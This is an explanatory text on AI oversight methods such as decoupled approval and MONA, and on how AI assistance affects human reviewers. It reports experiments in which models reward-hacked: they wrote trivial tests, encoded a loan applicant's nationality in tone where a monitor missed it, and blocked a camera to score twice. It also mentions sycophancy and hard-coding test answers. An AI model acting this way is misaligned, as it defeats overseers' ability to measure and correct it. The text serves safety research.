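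In the example, suppose tampering adds 5 points only to questions about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability $q$, those questions get an average recorded score of $5q$, while questions about the honest action get 1. Training favours tampering once $q$ exceeds 20%. Below 20% it favours honesty, which fits Uesato and colleagues' conjecture that the method can tolerate such actions while they are rare.

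A supervisor also has to judge actions that the policy does not carry out. In a code editor, the programmer might receive one edit but have to rate another that she won't use. She won't see how that other edit works in practice, so her verdict may be less accurate. Decoupled approval still trains the policy on mistakes she makes for reasons unrelated to tampering.

### Approval before the outcome

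An agent that works in several steps can also use an early step to make a later one easier to grade. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* when at least two steps of an unwanted strategy are necessary for its high score and neither is sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\omega^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j).$$

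Their alternative, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), credits it only with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. She makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 0.9, while the code passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the grade to the fraction of tests passed, so the test-writing step would earn 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. MONA counts only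 the grade for that step, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests.

In ten runs with each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests, even though both methods used the same grades. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, which may have affected how it learned.

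In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

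A third test used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box falling in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The agent was more likely to block the camera when training used a longer horizon, meaning that it took more future steps into account. If the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

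These benefits depend on judging a step before seeing its outcome. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made using it. The hidden signals returned, because a rewrite that conveyed the nationality led to better-scoring decisions.

Companies may want overseers to see more of what an output leads to. For example, checking whether code still works a month later could expose a mistake that looked correct at first. But if that result also determines the reward for earlier steps, the policy again gains from influencing how the company measures it. Using the later result only in audits avoids this incentive.

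MONA does not remove the incentive to sway the overseer who judges the current step. Farquhar and colleagues state this in their theorem on incentives and give sycophancy as an example of a problem the method cannot solve. Their coding model could still hard-code the expected answer for each test. A company can reduce such problems by making each step small enough for overseers to check.

MONA also excludes good strategies that overseers don't understand. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, since they thought developers could usually still detect and correct those models' faults.

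### Selection without an incentive

Decoupled approval and MONA can keep training from rewarding a policy for influencing later feedback, but they don't stop small biases in overseers' scores from compounding. When overseers give extra points to polished but wrong outputs, both methods still reward those outputs, which can then become more common in each round that starts from the previous policy.

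Choosing between versions can also favour influence that training did not reward, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Suppose version A's accept rate is 60% in both its first week and its eighth. Version B starts at 58%, but its users get used to accepting edits unread, and its rate reaches 66% by week eight. B would lose a one-week test but win a test in week eight. Choosing by audited correctness on cases saved before the test would remove the advantage B gains from its users' habits.

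### Help for overseers

Since these methods pass on overseers' mistakes, a company also has to make the overseers' verdicts more accurate. An AI assistant that points to relevant evidence can help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases in which the defendant had not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an assistant that supplied citations were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. Correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points in one category of major errors, and correct acceptances rose by 13 points in one category of minor errors. However, these results may not carry over to reviewing the outputs of a policy that has learned what its reviewers approve.

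The way a company presents assistance affects how much harm it does when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people using a fact-checking assistant to rate factual claims that the assistant was unsure about. When people saw only the assistant's evidence and search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims that it judged correctly. On claims that it misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, not a significant difference. Other forms of assistance helped more when the assistant was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

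Two further studies suggest that people do better when they have alternatives to consider. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but did not significantly raise it on questions the model got wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people identified which legal provision applied to reported online content. Some had "evaluative" assistance, which generally presents evidence for and against several options. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people with conventional explanations.

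In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time. They answered 55% of the questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always adopting its initial answer.

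Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less toward the model's initial answer and did better when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Reading both arguments could still be useful in oversight, where approving a wrong output may do more harm than rejecting a correct one. But the finding about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

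More research time does not necessarily make overseers more sceptical. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Some also received research guidance from the model that wrote the answers, but it gave them no overall advantage. Tests are a more independent check if the policy doesn't write them.

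When the overseer is a language model, more information can cause the opposite mistake, rejecting correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models on compliance tasks in which the evidence of any error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some of the overseers to reject correct work confidently, but did not make them miss errors. Overall accuracy can stay the same when this happens. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and an overseer goes from approving 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones to approving 80% and 10%. Its accuracy is 85% both times, but it now rejects twice as many correct outputs.

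### Assistants trained on the same verdicts

A company might train its assistant on the oversight data it already has, since these contain many examples of approved and rejected work. The assistant would then tend to overlook the errors that overseers overlook. If the overseer rejects an output whenever she or the assistant finds an error, the chance that a wrong output gets through is

$$P(\text{overseer misses it})\times P(\text{assistant misses it}\mid\text{overseer misses it}).$$

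Suppose overseers miss 40% of errors and the assistant misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 12% of errors get past both. But if the assistant misses 70% of the errors that overseers miss and only about 3% of the others, it still misses 30% overall, yet 28% of errors get past both. Testing the assistant alone would not reveal the difference.

Overseers may also drop a correct objection when the assistant finds nothing wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation with an answer may always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. If the company then trains the next assistant on those verdicts, the training data will include the current assistant's mistakes.

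Training the assistant on gold labels makes shared mistakes less likely, but these labels cost more than ordinary verdicts. The company can also randomly assign some overseers to work without the assistant, then audit the approvals of both groups. If overseers with the assistant approve more wrong outputs, the company should change or withdraw the assistance.
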